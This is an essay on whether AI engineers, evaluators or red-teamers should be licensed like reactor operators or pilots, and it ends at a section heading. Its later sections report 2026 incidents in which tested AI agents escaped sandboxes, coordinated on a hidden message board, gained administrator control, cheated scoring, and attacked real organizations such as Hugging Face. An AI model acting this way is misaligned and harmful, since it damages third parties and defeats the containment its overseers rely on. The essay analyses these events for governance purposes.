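# Who in AI Development Corresponds to a Licensed Pilot or Reactor Operator

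## What a reactor operator license and a pilot certificate allow

Governments license the people who operate nuclear reactors and fly aircraft, separately from the companies that employ them and the machines they run. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a license to each reactor operator, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a certificate to each pilot. No US agency issues a comparable credential for work on artificial intelligence, and it is unclear who would need one. It might be the engineers who train AI models, the testers who look for failures, the people who run the systems day to day, or the AI systems themselves, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Perhaps nobody would need one. The answer depends on what the two existing credentials permit and require.

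### The reactor operator's license

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for individuals are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 55), *Operators' Licenses*. As of July 2026, a person needs a license from the Commission to do the work of an operator or a senior operator.

Who counts as a reactor operator depends on the definition of a control. The NRC defines a reactor's controls as "apparatus and mechanisms the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing, holding steady or dying away. Control rods, which absorb neutrons and which operators move into and out of the core, are the obvious example. Much of the rest of a power station falls outside the definition, and plants employ workers without an NRC license to open valves and start pumps. The definition depends on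 physical effect, not on rank or expertise. Even the physicist who designed the core may not move a control rod without a license.

Part 55 covers anyone who manipulates the controls and anyone the company designates to direct the licensed work of operators. The second group needs a senior operator license, which allows them both to manipulate the controls and to direct others who do. A shift supervisor therefore needs the senior license even if they never touch the controls.

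The NRC exempts some people from the license requirement if a licensed person is present and directs their work. A student may manipulate the controls of a research or training reactor, and a trainee in a company's approved program may manipulate reactor controls, when supervised in this way by a licensed operator or senior operator. Workers may also load and unload fuel, but the supervisor must be a senior operator.

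To get a reactor operator license, an applicant needs an employer. The company that will employ the applicant must ask the NRC in writing to administer the examination and must certify that it needs an operator. The applicant must show that they have performed at least five significant control manipulations that affected reactivity or power, either on the plant itself or on a simulator modeled on it. They must also pass a medical check, a written examination and an operating test.

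Under the *Licenses* subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, the holder of a reactor operator license cannot transfer it, and it is valid only for the facility and controls it names. A license can name two or more reactors, but the operator may not run a reactor that isn't named, even one of identical design. The holder must also keep working, which at a power reactor means at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before resuming the job.

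A reactor operator license expires after six years, or sooner if the holder leaves the company or the company decides the holder no longer needs it. According to FindLaw's *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*, the company has 30 days to tell the NRC about a departure, a permanent reassignment or a disabling illness. An operator who moves to another plant has to apply again through the new employer. The NRC can revoke, suspend or modify a license, and it looks at past violations and reprimands when an operator asks for renewal.

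For one class of newer plant, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* replaces individual license applications with a general license for anyone whose job may involve the controls.

### The pilot's certificate

The FAA's system has more layers because pilots fly many kinds of aircraft. A pilot's certificate has a grade and carries ratings for particular kinds of aircraft. Angle of Attack's *Certificates and Ratings Issued Under This Part*, a flight school's reprint of section 61.5 of Title 14, lists six grades: student, sport, recreational, private, commercial and airline transport. In general, a private pilot flies for personal purposes, a commercial pilot may fly for pay, and the captain of an airliner needs the airline transport certificate.

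Ratings limit which aircraft a certificate holder may fly. Category and class ratings cover broad groups, such as single-engine airplanes that operate from land. A type rating covers one type of aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, in force in August 2026, requires anyone acting as pilot in command of a large aircraft, a turbojet or a powered-lift aircraft (one that can take off vertically and then fly on its wings) to hold a type rating. The FAA's plain-language guidance puts the weight threshold for large aircraft at 12,500 pounds. Someone with thousands of hours in light propeller planes may not captain a small business jet without the rating for that jet.

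Below that threshold the FAA relies on endorsements, an instructor's signed statements in the pilot's logbook. A pilot needs one to command an airplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower, and another for an airplane with a tailwheel. Similarly, for aircraft that the FAA designates as having simplified flight controls, a pilot needs training on the specific model and an instructor's finding of proficiency in it, even though these aircraft are easier to handle.

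The FAA has special rules for two light helicopters, the Robinson R-22 and R-44, in 14 CFR Part 61. The rules apply even to someone who only wants to handle the controls. To command an R-22, a pilot must have logged 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in that model, or have taken at least 10 hours of instruction in it on listed emergencies and received an endorsement. A pilot who qualifies through instruction must pass a flight review in the R-22 after 12 months to continue commanding it, unless they have logged the required hours by then.

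The FAA also relaxes its rating requirements in some cases where few people on the aircraft are exposed to the pilot's inexperience. A certificated pilot may fly an experimental aircraft without the usual ratings if no passengers are aboard. The agency may also authorize a pilot to fly without a required type rating for up to 60 days, for purposes such as a test flight or a ferry flight (one that only moves the aircraft), with only essential crew aboard.

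Unlike a reactor operator license, a pilot certificate stays with the person regardless of employer, a difference that matters for AI. A pilot who changes airlines keeps it, though the new airline will have its own training. The permission ends when the FAA suspends or revokes the certificate, or when it is surrendered or expires.

### Who decides in an emergency

Both industries allow someone to break the rules when following them would be more dangerous. They give that power to different people.

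In aviation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft, under section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General* flight rules. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule of Part 91 to the extent the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. The pilot in command also decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly and must discontinue the flight when an unsafe mechanical, electrical or structural condition arises. *Who's the Boss*, an article from AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, calls the emergency clause advance permission to break the rules and compares it to the authority of a sailing ship's captain. That description is fair as long as the reader remembers that the permission applies only in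 a real, immediate emergency and only as far as the emergency requires.

For reactors, sections 50.54(x) and (y) of Title 10, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, let the company that holds the plant's license depart from a license condition or a technical specification (an operating limit written into the license) in an emergency. The company may do this only when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the license is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, "as a minimum", must approve the departure beforehand.

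Under that phrase, the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure from the license, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice issued for comment. If more senior company staff are available, they make the decision, and they need neither a senior operator license nor a senior operator's agreement. The NRC was correcting a belief among some people in the industry that the senior operator had the last word. In 2004 it had approved an industry template for security plans under which the highest-ranking company official on the scene needed a senior operator's approval to depart from the license. The template was one acceptable way to comply, and companies were free to choose another. The NRC issued the notice under the same title in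 October 2008, according to its list of *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008).

The pilot's authority is personal and final, and Section 91.3 has no clause that gives the decision to a more senior person at the airline. A senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can make the decision, and works under a chain of command. An AI practitioner with the power to overrule an employer would therefore be closer to a pilot than to a reactor operator.

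### People who are not operators

Power stations and airlines depend on skilled people who are not operators but whose mistakes can kill. A designer decides how the reactor or aircraft will behave, sometimes decades before an accident, and is usually absent when it happens. An inspector examines the machine and reports on it. A mechanic changes the machine, normally before it goes back into service. The FAA certificates mechanics too, under separate rules, so a personal credential does not by itself make someone an operator.

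A plant manager can have general authority over the site, and outrank everyone in the control room, without holding a license. Under the 2008 reading, an unlicensed manager may also make the emergency decision. But a manager whom the company designates to direct the operators' licensed work falls under Part 55 and needs the senior license.

The company that operates the reactor, which the NRC calls the facility licensee, has obligations that no individual could carry. For example, it must maintain emergency plans and take reasonable steps to insure each reactor site for $1.06 billion, or for whatever private insurers generally offer if that is less. It may not let anyone without an operator license manipulate the controls, apart from the trainees and fuel handlers already described. Similarly, an airline is responsible for operational control, meaning the decisions to start, conduct or end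 a flight, while the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives each pilot in command full authority over the crew in flight and responsibility for the passengers' safety. In both industries, the individual credential adds a second responsible party without changing the company's duties.

### Licensing and certification

Aviation and nuclear power use "license" and "certificate" loosely, and people debating AI tend to repeat the confusion. Licensing bars anyone without permission from doing the work, while certification attests that a person is competent but leaves the work open to others. In most US states, for example, a car mechanic can earn a certificate from a private testing body but doesn't need one to repair cars.

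By this definition a pilot certificate is a license, because the FAA bars people without one from commanding an aircraft. Some nuclear jobs fall between licensing and certification. At sites that store spent fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator requirements* allows only "trained and certified personnel" and people under their direct visual supervision to operate equipment important to safety. This excludes everyone else from the work, as licensing does, but the site's own program certifies the staff and the NRC issues them no individual license. At a permanently shut-down reactor, a certified fuel handler, who has qualified through a training program and holds no operator license, may approve an emergency departure from the plant's license.

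In any proposal to credential AI practitioners, the credential's name matters less than whether people without it may still do the work, and whether the body that grants it is independent of the employer and can revoke it.

### Five features of the operator's role

No regulation lists the features that make someone an operator. Five can be drawn from the rules above.

An operator acts directly on the hazard, as the NRC's definition of controls reflects. The term also covers the person who supervises the one acting, as the senior operator's license and the role of pilot in command both show.

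Operators also generally work while the system is running. To count as active, a reactor operator must hold a position on a shift crew, and a pilot in command has authority over a flight in progress. Most plants load fuel with the reactor shut down, but the NRC still requires a senior operator to be present, presumably because rearranging fuel changes reactivity. So work on an idle system can count as operating it if the work affects the same hazard.

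Pilots and reactor operators have personal authority to stop the systems they operate. This is clearest for pilots, who have final authority over a flight and must discontinue it if it becomes unsafe. The rules for reactor operators are less direct. They must practice shutting the plant down, and in an emergency a senior operator's approval is enough to depart from the plant's license conditions when nobody more senior is available.

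The fourth feature is that an examiner can test competence on the particular system. An operator license covers a specific plant, and a type rating covers a specific type of aircraft. Both depend on the system staying much the same between the test and the work, and the NRC requires operators to keep up with changes to the plant.

Finally, the permission belongs to a person, and a regulator can withdraw it from that person while the company goes on operating.

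These features do not matter equally in an argument about AI. A legislature could create a permission that a regulator can withdraw for almost any job, and an employer could give almost anyone the authority to stop an operation. But a statute cannot make a job involve acting directly on a live hazard. Examinability falls in between, because a regulator can write a test but cannot keep the subject matter from changing. A candidate for the operator's role in AI who lacks only the permission is therefore a much better match than one who does not act directly on the hazard.

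### The stages of AI work

Comparing AI with nuclear technology is common and contested. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, on subjects from arms races and international treaties to domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies and other non-state actors do much of the research, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it is informative to find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Similarly, we learn something about a stage of AI work when we find that operator licenses don't fit it.

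The work begins with a training run. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model does well at its task, which for a language model is at first predicting text. Engineers choose the data, the size of the model and settings such as how large each adjustment should be. The run then uses thousands of chips, often for weeks or months. Engineers on call watch graphs of the model's error, replace failed hardware, and can pause the run or return to a saved copy. In further training, people or automated scoring programs reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. In some of this training, the model uses software tools in practice environments, so it can be taking actions well before anyone outside the company has access to it.

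Testing overlaps with training. Evaluators design and run tests of what the model can do and tends to do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Red-teamers are evaluators who try to make the model fail or cause harm. They may work for the developer, a specialist firm or a government institute. Other people decide what to do about their findings.

The developer's managers decide whether to release a model, and the form of release affects who can intervene afterwards. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access can watch how customers use it, block an account, add filters or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the parameters lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and cannot recall the copies.

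After a model is released, the organizations and people who put it to use are called deployers. A hospital, for example, might use a model to draft letters, with a staff member reading each one before it goes out. AI companies sometimes call this kind of business customer an "operator", a usage unrelated to reactor licensing. The developer may also have its own staff who look for misuse across all its customers.

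When a model is used as an agent, it has tools such as a web browser, an email account or the ability to run programs, and it takes many steps toward a goal without approval of each one. A person sets the goal and the permissions and may be asked to approve certain actions, but may also be supervising several agents at once or look only at the finished result. If the tools act on the world as control rods act on a reactor core, then the model is the one operating them for most of the task.

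## The case for licensing the engineers who train models

Engineers are obvious candidates for a license because a model cannot operate anything until they build it. A broad version of the proposal would license everyone who builds AI for sale, and a narrower one would license only the engineers on duty during a training run.

### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the broad case in an essay for the website Lawfare, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), and then at length in a law review article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She argues that harmful AI comes from bad engineering, by people who either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. One of her examples is the rush to build tools for diagnosing COVID-19 and predicting its course. Developers released hundreds within months, and took some from first design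 to use in four weeks. A later review of 62 such models concluded that none were fit for clinical use. By then, hospitals were using some of the tools on patients.

Sharma's remedy is a mandatory license. In the essay she left open whether Congress or the states should create it, but in the article she prefers a single federal board because AI products cross state lines. The board would decide which degrees, examinations and work experience an applicant needs, and it would work with professional associations on codes of conduct and detailed technical guidelines. Colleagues and members of the public could complain about, say, an engineer who never audited the training data for privacy violations. The board could fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the license. Sharma thinks medical boards have disciplined doctors too rarely and kept the number of doctors too low. She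 would therefore put lay members on the AI board, and she suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.

The license would also change how courts treat engineers. In a malpractice case, a court judges a doctor against customary care, meaning what competent doctors do, as other doctors testify. US courts have declined to apply this standard to computer specialists, partly because no law requires such specialists to hold a license. Under Sharma's scheme, someone harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer for malpractice, and the engineer could respond that they had followed accepted practice. A bad outcome alone would not prove fault. An engineer could also follow a minority view, such as that generative AI should only quote word for word from identifiable sources, as long as responsible experts supported it.

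Sharma also wants the license to protect engineers from their own managers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean neglecting some of them, because neglect is malpractice. Similarly, if the profession concluded that publishing the parameters of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta couldn't make its engineers do it. An engineer who quit would keep the license, as a pilot does. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance and therefore to avoid ordering them to violate the profession's standards.

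An engineer who could overrule the company in this way would have authority like a pilot's. But the protection depends on the profession having a definite rule. Where experts disagree, any respectable view meets the standard of customary care, so a company whose engineer refuses to go ahead can look for another licensed engineer who sincerely sees no problem. The profession is unlikely to have a settled rule on whether a new model is too dangerous to finish training, which is the sort of question on which an engineer would most want protection.

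Large teams build AI products, which makes it hard to say whose license is at stake. Sharma bases her answer on the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the design he wasn't managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma proposes that one engineer give final approval to each AI product and be responsible for everything from the training data to the red-teaming.

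Sharma leaves the board to decide which borderline tasks count as AI engineering. Training models certainly would, and choosing a model's configuration probably would, but she doesn't decide whether collecting data or testing models should. She exempts academic research and open-source work because she thinks a license is for people who offer a product or service to the public. The NRC bases its requirement on hazard, and requires licensed operators at research reactors as well as at power stations. Under Sharma's rule, a laboratory might not need a licensed engineer to train a highly capable model for research if it never sold the model.

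### Responses to Sharma

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, has argued for holding software engineers to a professional standard of care, but he doubts the standard suits AI engineers, whose field is young and has little consensus on how to do the work. Sharma replies that these are reasons to license them, because a profession with a board would have to develop standards. She also thinks some minimum standards already exist, such as knowing the basic statistics needed to judge whether a model suits its use, and that people now build models without meeting them. Her reply works better for that kind of incompetence than for the largest models, whose abilities even the best engineers can't predict.

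The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of the idea, but that it had never seemed feasible to him and he wasn't sure it was feasible now. He points out that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. It has not produced a general requirement in the United States. One of his readers asked how anyone would enforce a license when people can download and run a model made anywhere in the world, or build one however they want. That is a serious problem for a rule that covers everyone who builds AI, but less serious for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and which few organizations can afford.

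*AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes an oath like the one doctors take, but an oath without a license would not bar anyone from the work. Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI*, a short blog post, proposes a license "to develop-and-operate" powerful AI, which a regulator could revoke because of an individual's actions. The post's example is a hospital using a diagnostic tool, so the license seems to cover users as well as builders, but the post does not say exactly who would hold it.

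David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. A mention is far from a bill, and Sharma expects the process to take years.

### What the engineers on watch do

The narrow version of the licensing proposal covers the engineers on duty during a training run but leaves out data specialists and product teams. These engineers' shifts are the closest thing in AI development to work in a reactor's control room.

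Meta published an unusually full record of this work in the 114-page logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it trained on about a thousand chips between November 2021 and January 2022. The logbook documents the on-call engineers who kept the run going. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the model was training for only 52 to 59 percent of that period.

Engineers' work starts before the training run, when they check that the software works correctly. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, reports that the laboratory's staff received outside changes to the training software they use 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, the staff run 50 training steps and check that three readings exactly match those from an earlier run. The readings are the loss (the model's average error on its training data), the gradient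 norm (the overall size of the correction computed from the latest data) and peak memory use.

During the run, Meta's team spent much of each day watching graphs of training progress and machine health, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes. They decided on the spot whether to pause the run, go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the model) or replace a failing machine.

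Most interruptions come from hardware. The chips work in lockstep, so one failed chip stops the whole run. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the engineers who trained K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, had hardware trouble almost every week with 480 chips. They kept four spare machines, replaced any machine that failed, and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. Larger runs stop more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

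Instabilities in the learning itself need more judgment. The most common is the loss spike, which *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, without recovery for some time. Google's PaLM model had about twenty, according to a review of earlier logs in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). Each time, Google's engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data that came next. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. They had to pick one at which the model was still healthy, or the loss would diverge again. At one point they also switched optimization methods, saw progress stall, and switched back.

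Finally, someone decides when to end the training run. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its team extended training by 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after other researchers published new findings on how much data large models need (*BLOOM*, 2022).

Software has taken over much of the routine work of watching a training run. In 2024, developers usually restarted interrupted runs by hand, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, but some teams had already automated the job. *HLAT* (2024) reports that one team's system was running 78 percent of the time without automatic recovery and 99 percent with it. Automation handled 99 percent of the 419 failures in the Llama 3 run, according to slides from a talk on training hosted at sam.onl (2026). Smaller teams can lag behind. The engineers who trained the Salamandra models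 resubmitted each interrupted job by hand, though *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that their scheduling software could do most of this for them. A license for the people on watch would therefore mostly concern diagnosing instabilities and deciding whether to continue a run.

### How well the engineers fit the operator's role

Both versions could give engineers a permission that a regulator can withdraw. They differ on the other features.

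The engineers Sharma would license do most of their work before anyone uses the system, and they can stop it only by refusing to approve it. Once they have approved a product and the company has released it, the license gives them no control over the running system. It also isn't clear what an examiner would test them on. Sharma expects engineers to specialize by field, such as medical diagnosis or national security, much as doctors do. A specialty in medical AI is broader than a pilot's type rating and far broader than a license for a single named reactor.

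The engineers on watch during a training run are a closer match to pilots and reactor operators, because they act while the run is in progress and routinely pause and restart it. Abandoning a run for good costs more, and managers presumably make that decision at most companies. An examiner could also test these engineers on the chips and software they will use, and could replay old loss spikes to see how they respond. Testing them on the model itself would be harder, because each large run produces a model that nobody has worked with before, whereas a reactor operator trains on a plant that already exists.

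The last point of comparison, direct action on the hazard, raises the main objection. A reactor operator who withdraws the wrong control rod can raise the power of the core within seconds. An engineer who sets the learning rate too high wastes computing time and ends up with a worse model, but endangers nobody outside the company. Even a training run that collapses usually produces a model too broken to do much harm. Reactor operators also have instruments that measure the thing that could hurt people, whereas the training loss measures only how well a model predicts its training data. A smoothly falling loss doesn't reveal whether the model has learned to help with a cyberattack, so a run can go perfectly and still produce a dangerous model.

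On this view, the engineer resembles a reactor designer. The designer's choices may matter more than anything an operator does later, but they take effect through a machine that other people run. The NRC doesn't license designers as operators, even though much depends on their choices. Sharma's examples fit the designer better. The Hyatt engineer approved a change to the plan for a walkway, which nobody operates. Her precedents come mostly from medicine, law, accounting and civil engineering, and she cites federal pilot and reactor operator licenses only in a footnote, as examples of licensing by the federal government. So her proposal doesn't depend on comparing training engineers to operators. It could be a good idea even if they are designers, because many governments license the engineers who design bridges.

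### Replies to the objection

Sharma argues for acting early because safeguards added at the end are easy to get around and because other people can retrain a model to behave badly. This is a good reason to care about what engineers do during training. But the objection already grants that designers matter, so Sharma's argument doesn't show that engineers are operators rather than designers.

A better reply draws on fuel loading, which the NRC requires a senior operator to supervise even when the reactor is shut down. An advocate of the narrow license could say that training is like loading the core, since it puts into the parameters whatever the model will later be able to do. The weakness of this argument is timing. Loading fuel is dangerous because a chain reaction could start during the work, but in the early stage of training, when a model only predicts text, its predictions are used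 only to calculate the loss.

The engineers could also learn about dangerous abilities before the run ends. The K2 team saved 360 checkpoints, and evaluators could in principle test any of them. If the engineers on watch had those results, continuing a run would become a decision about safety. The BLOOM team extended its run to get a better model, but further training can add dangerous abilities along with useful ones. But the engineers would depend on the evaluators to know when to stop.

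The objection is weakest for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. If the tasks involve tools, many copies of the model may be writing programs, browsing websites and sending commands to other computers at the same time. Developers try to confine these agents to practice environments, but an agent can reach a real company's server through a gap in the confinement while it is still in training. Any harm then happens during the run, and an engineer who halts the run also stops the agents, though this doesn't undo what they have already done outside.

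The engineer on watch in a run of this kind acts directly on a hazard, and so is close to being an operator. But the job requires different skills from handling loss spikes. The engineer now watches the reward, which also rises when an agent cheats the scoring program, so cheating looks like success. To notice a break-in, someone has to read the agents' commands and network traffic, and at many companies that person would more likely work in security than in training.

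A narrow license would therefore make most sense for whoever supervises runs in which a model uses tools, whatever their job title. It would have to cover even runs in which the developer believes the agents have no access to the outside world, because the dangerous cases include those in which that belief is wrong.

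## The case for licensing red-teamers and evaluators

Developers also give models tools for testing, and some of these tests are hazardous by design. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator gives it a target and the means to attack, and often switches off the filters that would block such a request from a customer, because otherwise the test would partly measure the filters. The evaluator decides which tools and networks the model can reach, how many copies to run and for how long, and can end the test early.

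The case for licensing evaluators is that some tests require them to create a hazard on purpose and control it before anyone knows what the model can do, which is what the test is meant to find out. On several occasions in 2026, models under test attacked real organizations.

### Test pilots and test reactors

Aviation has rules for operating a machine whose behavior is still uncertain. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA approves the design, and approval requires test flights. The FAA issues an experimental airworthiness certificate, which lets the manufacturer fly the unapproved aircraft for stated purposes, such as research or showing that the design meets the rules. Until the flights show that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics, the pilot must stay inside an assigned test area, over open water or sparsely populated land with little air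 traffic. The operator may not carry passengers or cargo for hire.

In the United States, a test pilot needs a pilot certificate, and a manufacturer seeking approval of a design must supply a suitably certificated pilot for the test flights. But the FAA has no special certificate for test pilots and relies more on keeping the aircraft away from people. In the European Union, a pilot also needs a flight test rating, earned through an approved course, to command the more demanding test flights on many aircraft.

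Test reactors are a stricter precedent. They exist to expose fuel and materials to intense radiation, and they sell no electricity. The NRC generally applies the term to research facilities with a thermal power above 10 megawatts, or above 1 megawatt if they have certain experimental equipment in the core. Anyone at the controls needs an operator license, as at a power station, though some requirements are lighter. For example, an operator at a test reactor needs only four hours of work per calendar quarter to keep the license active.

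The government decides who may operate prototype aircraft and test reactors, even though neither is a product in public use. This is a better model for AI testing than Sharma's license, which would exempt research.

Other fields also require permission before hazardous testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviews US rules on work done before a product's release. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before possessing certain dangerous pathogens, and a company needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency before testing a new pesticide. Most of these permissions belong to the organization. The pathogen rules include a security assessment of individuals, but it covers whether they can be trusted with the material, not their skill in handling it.

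The FAA can rely on a test area to contain an aircraft, but a model trained to complete difficult tasks may look for a way out of its test environment.

### OpenAI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It had configured and run the test, ExploitGym, itself. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI removed the filters it uses in its public products and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments, intending them to have no direct internet access.

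METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

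OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board of this kind and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

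The people who led the response on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand what it implied, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), though colleagues had seen it twice. OpenAI's technical report doesn't identify any one person as in charge throughout the test.

The June 27 decision is the best evidence for a license. The on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. A person trained to run hazardous tests would presumably stop whenever the system did something outside the limits of the test, and wait until someone could explain why. Pilots do the same when a prototype behaves unexpectedly.

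This argument benefits from hindsight. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorized attack together, so an examination written in 2025 might not have included a question about it. But some of the risk was visible in OpenAI's results. Before the incident, there were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. A careful evaluator could have removed the tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable, or at least told the agents that they could give up.

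OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if an automated monitor pages them and they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also developing tools to halt tests across the company and to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. It plans to decide who may pause a test and who may approve a restart.

OpenAI believes that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But on June 27 an alert reached people, and they let the run continue. The 30-minute rule therefore probably matters more than the new monitoring, because staff now need a reason to continue a run, whereas before they seem to have needed a reason to stop one. OpenAI could adopt this rule without a license, which somewhat weakens the case for requiring one, although an employer can also drop a rule it has adopted.

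A license would also have given regulators someone to discipline. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). State officials could investigate the company, but no individual held a license that they could suspend.

### The tests that Irregular built

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic shared control of these tests with a contractor, the security-testing firm Irregular, which had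 built the environments. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one incident, a model got into a company database that held several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

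Irregular's engineers also mistakenly gave the invented target company in one exercise a name that matched a real internet domain. They normally check for this, but the domain was obscure and the check missed it, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model targeted the real domain.

Nobody was watching closely enough to notice the incidents. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security monitoring wasn't much help because it flags attacks, and the models were there to attack. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

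A qualified person could have prevented these incidents by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run, without reading thousands of transcripts. Anthropic lists checking the internet connections in advance among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A pilot in command has a similar duty to decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Anthropic wrote that the models had no internet access, but Irregular ran the machines that gave them access, and neither company had anyone responsible for confirming that the machines matched Anthropic's description.

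Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model and runs at least thousands of simulations. A test director with a pilot's authority could refuse to start until someone had checked the sandbox's connections, whatever the customer's deadline. Sharma wants a license to protect engineers in this way. The protection would work better here than in a dispute over whether to finish training a model, because experts can't reasonably disagree about whether a sandbox is connected to the internet.

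Irregular also ran the environments behind an incident that Meta disclosed and another that involved OpenAI's models, ComplexDiscovery reports. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident came from the issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. A law that covered only model developers would therefore have missed the engineers who built the faulty test. A license for whoever configures a hazardous test would cover them, even if they work for a contractor.

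The testers were only partly to blame. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure in the model's own conduct. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had disregarded strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the malicious-package run and made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better tester would have kept the model away from real systems but would not have made it less willing to attack them.

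Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the company resumed its external cyber tests after pausing them. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions. The tester should verify the sandbox before each evaluation and have the model try to escape, under close human supervision. The tester should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and use a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. These rules are sensible, and a license could require a test director to follow all of them. But they apply to organizations, and they don't require the individual who runs the test to show any particular competence.

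Irregular has expanded its manual review of what models do during tests and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to recheck invented names before every run.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

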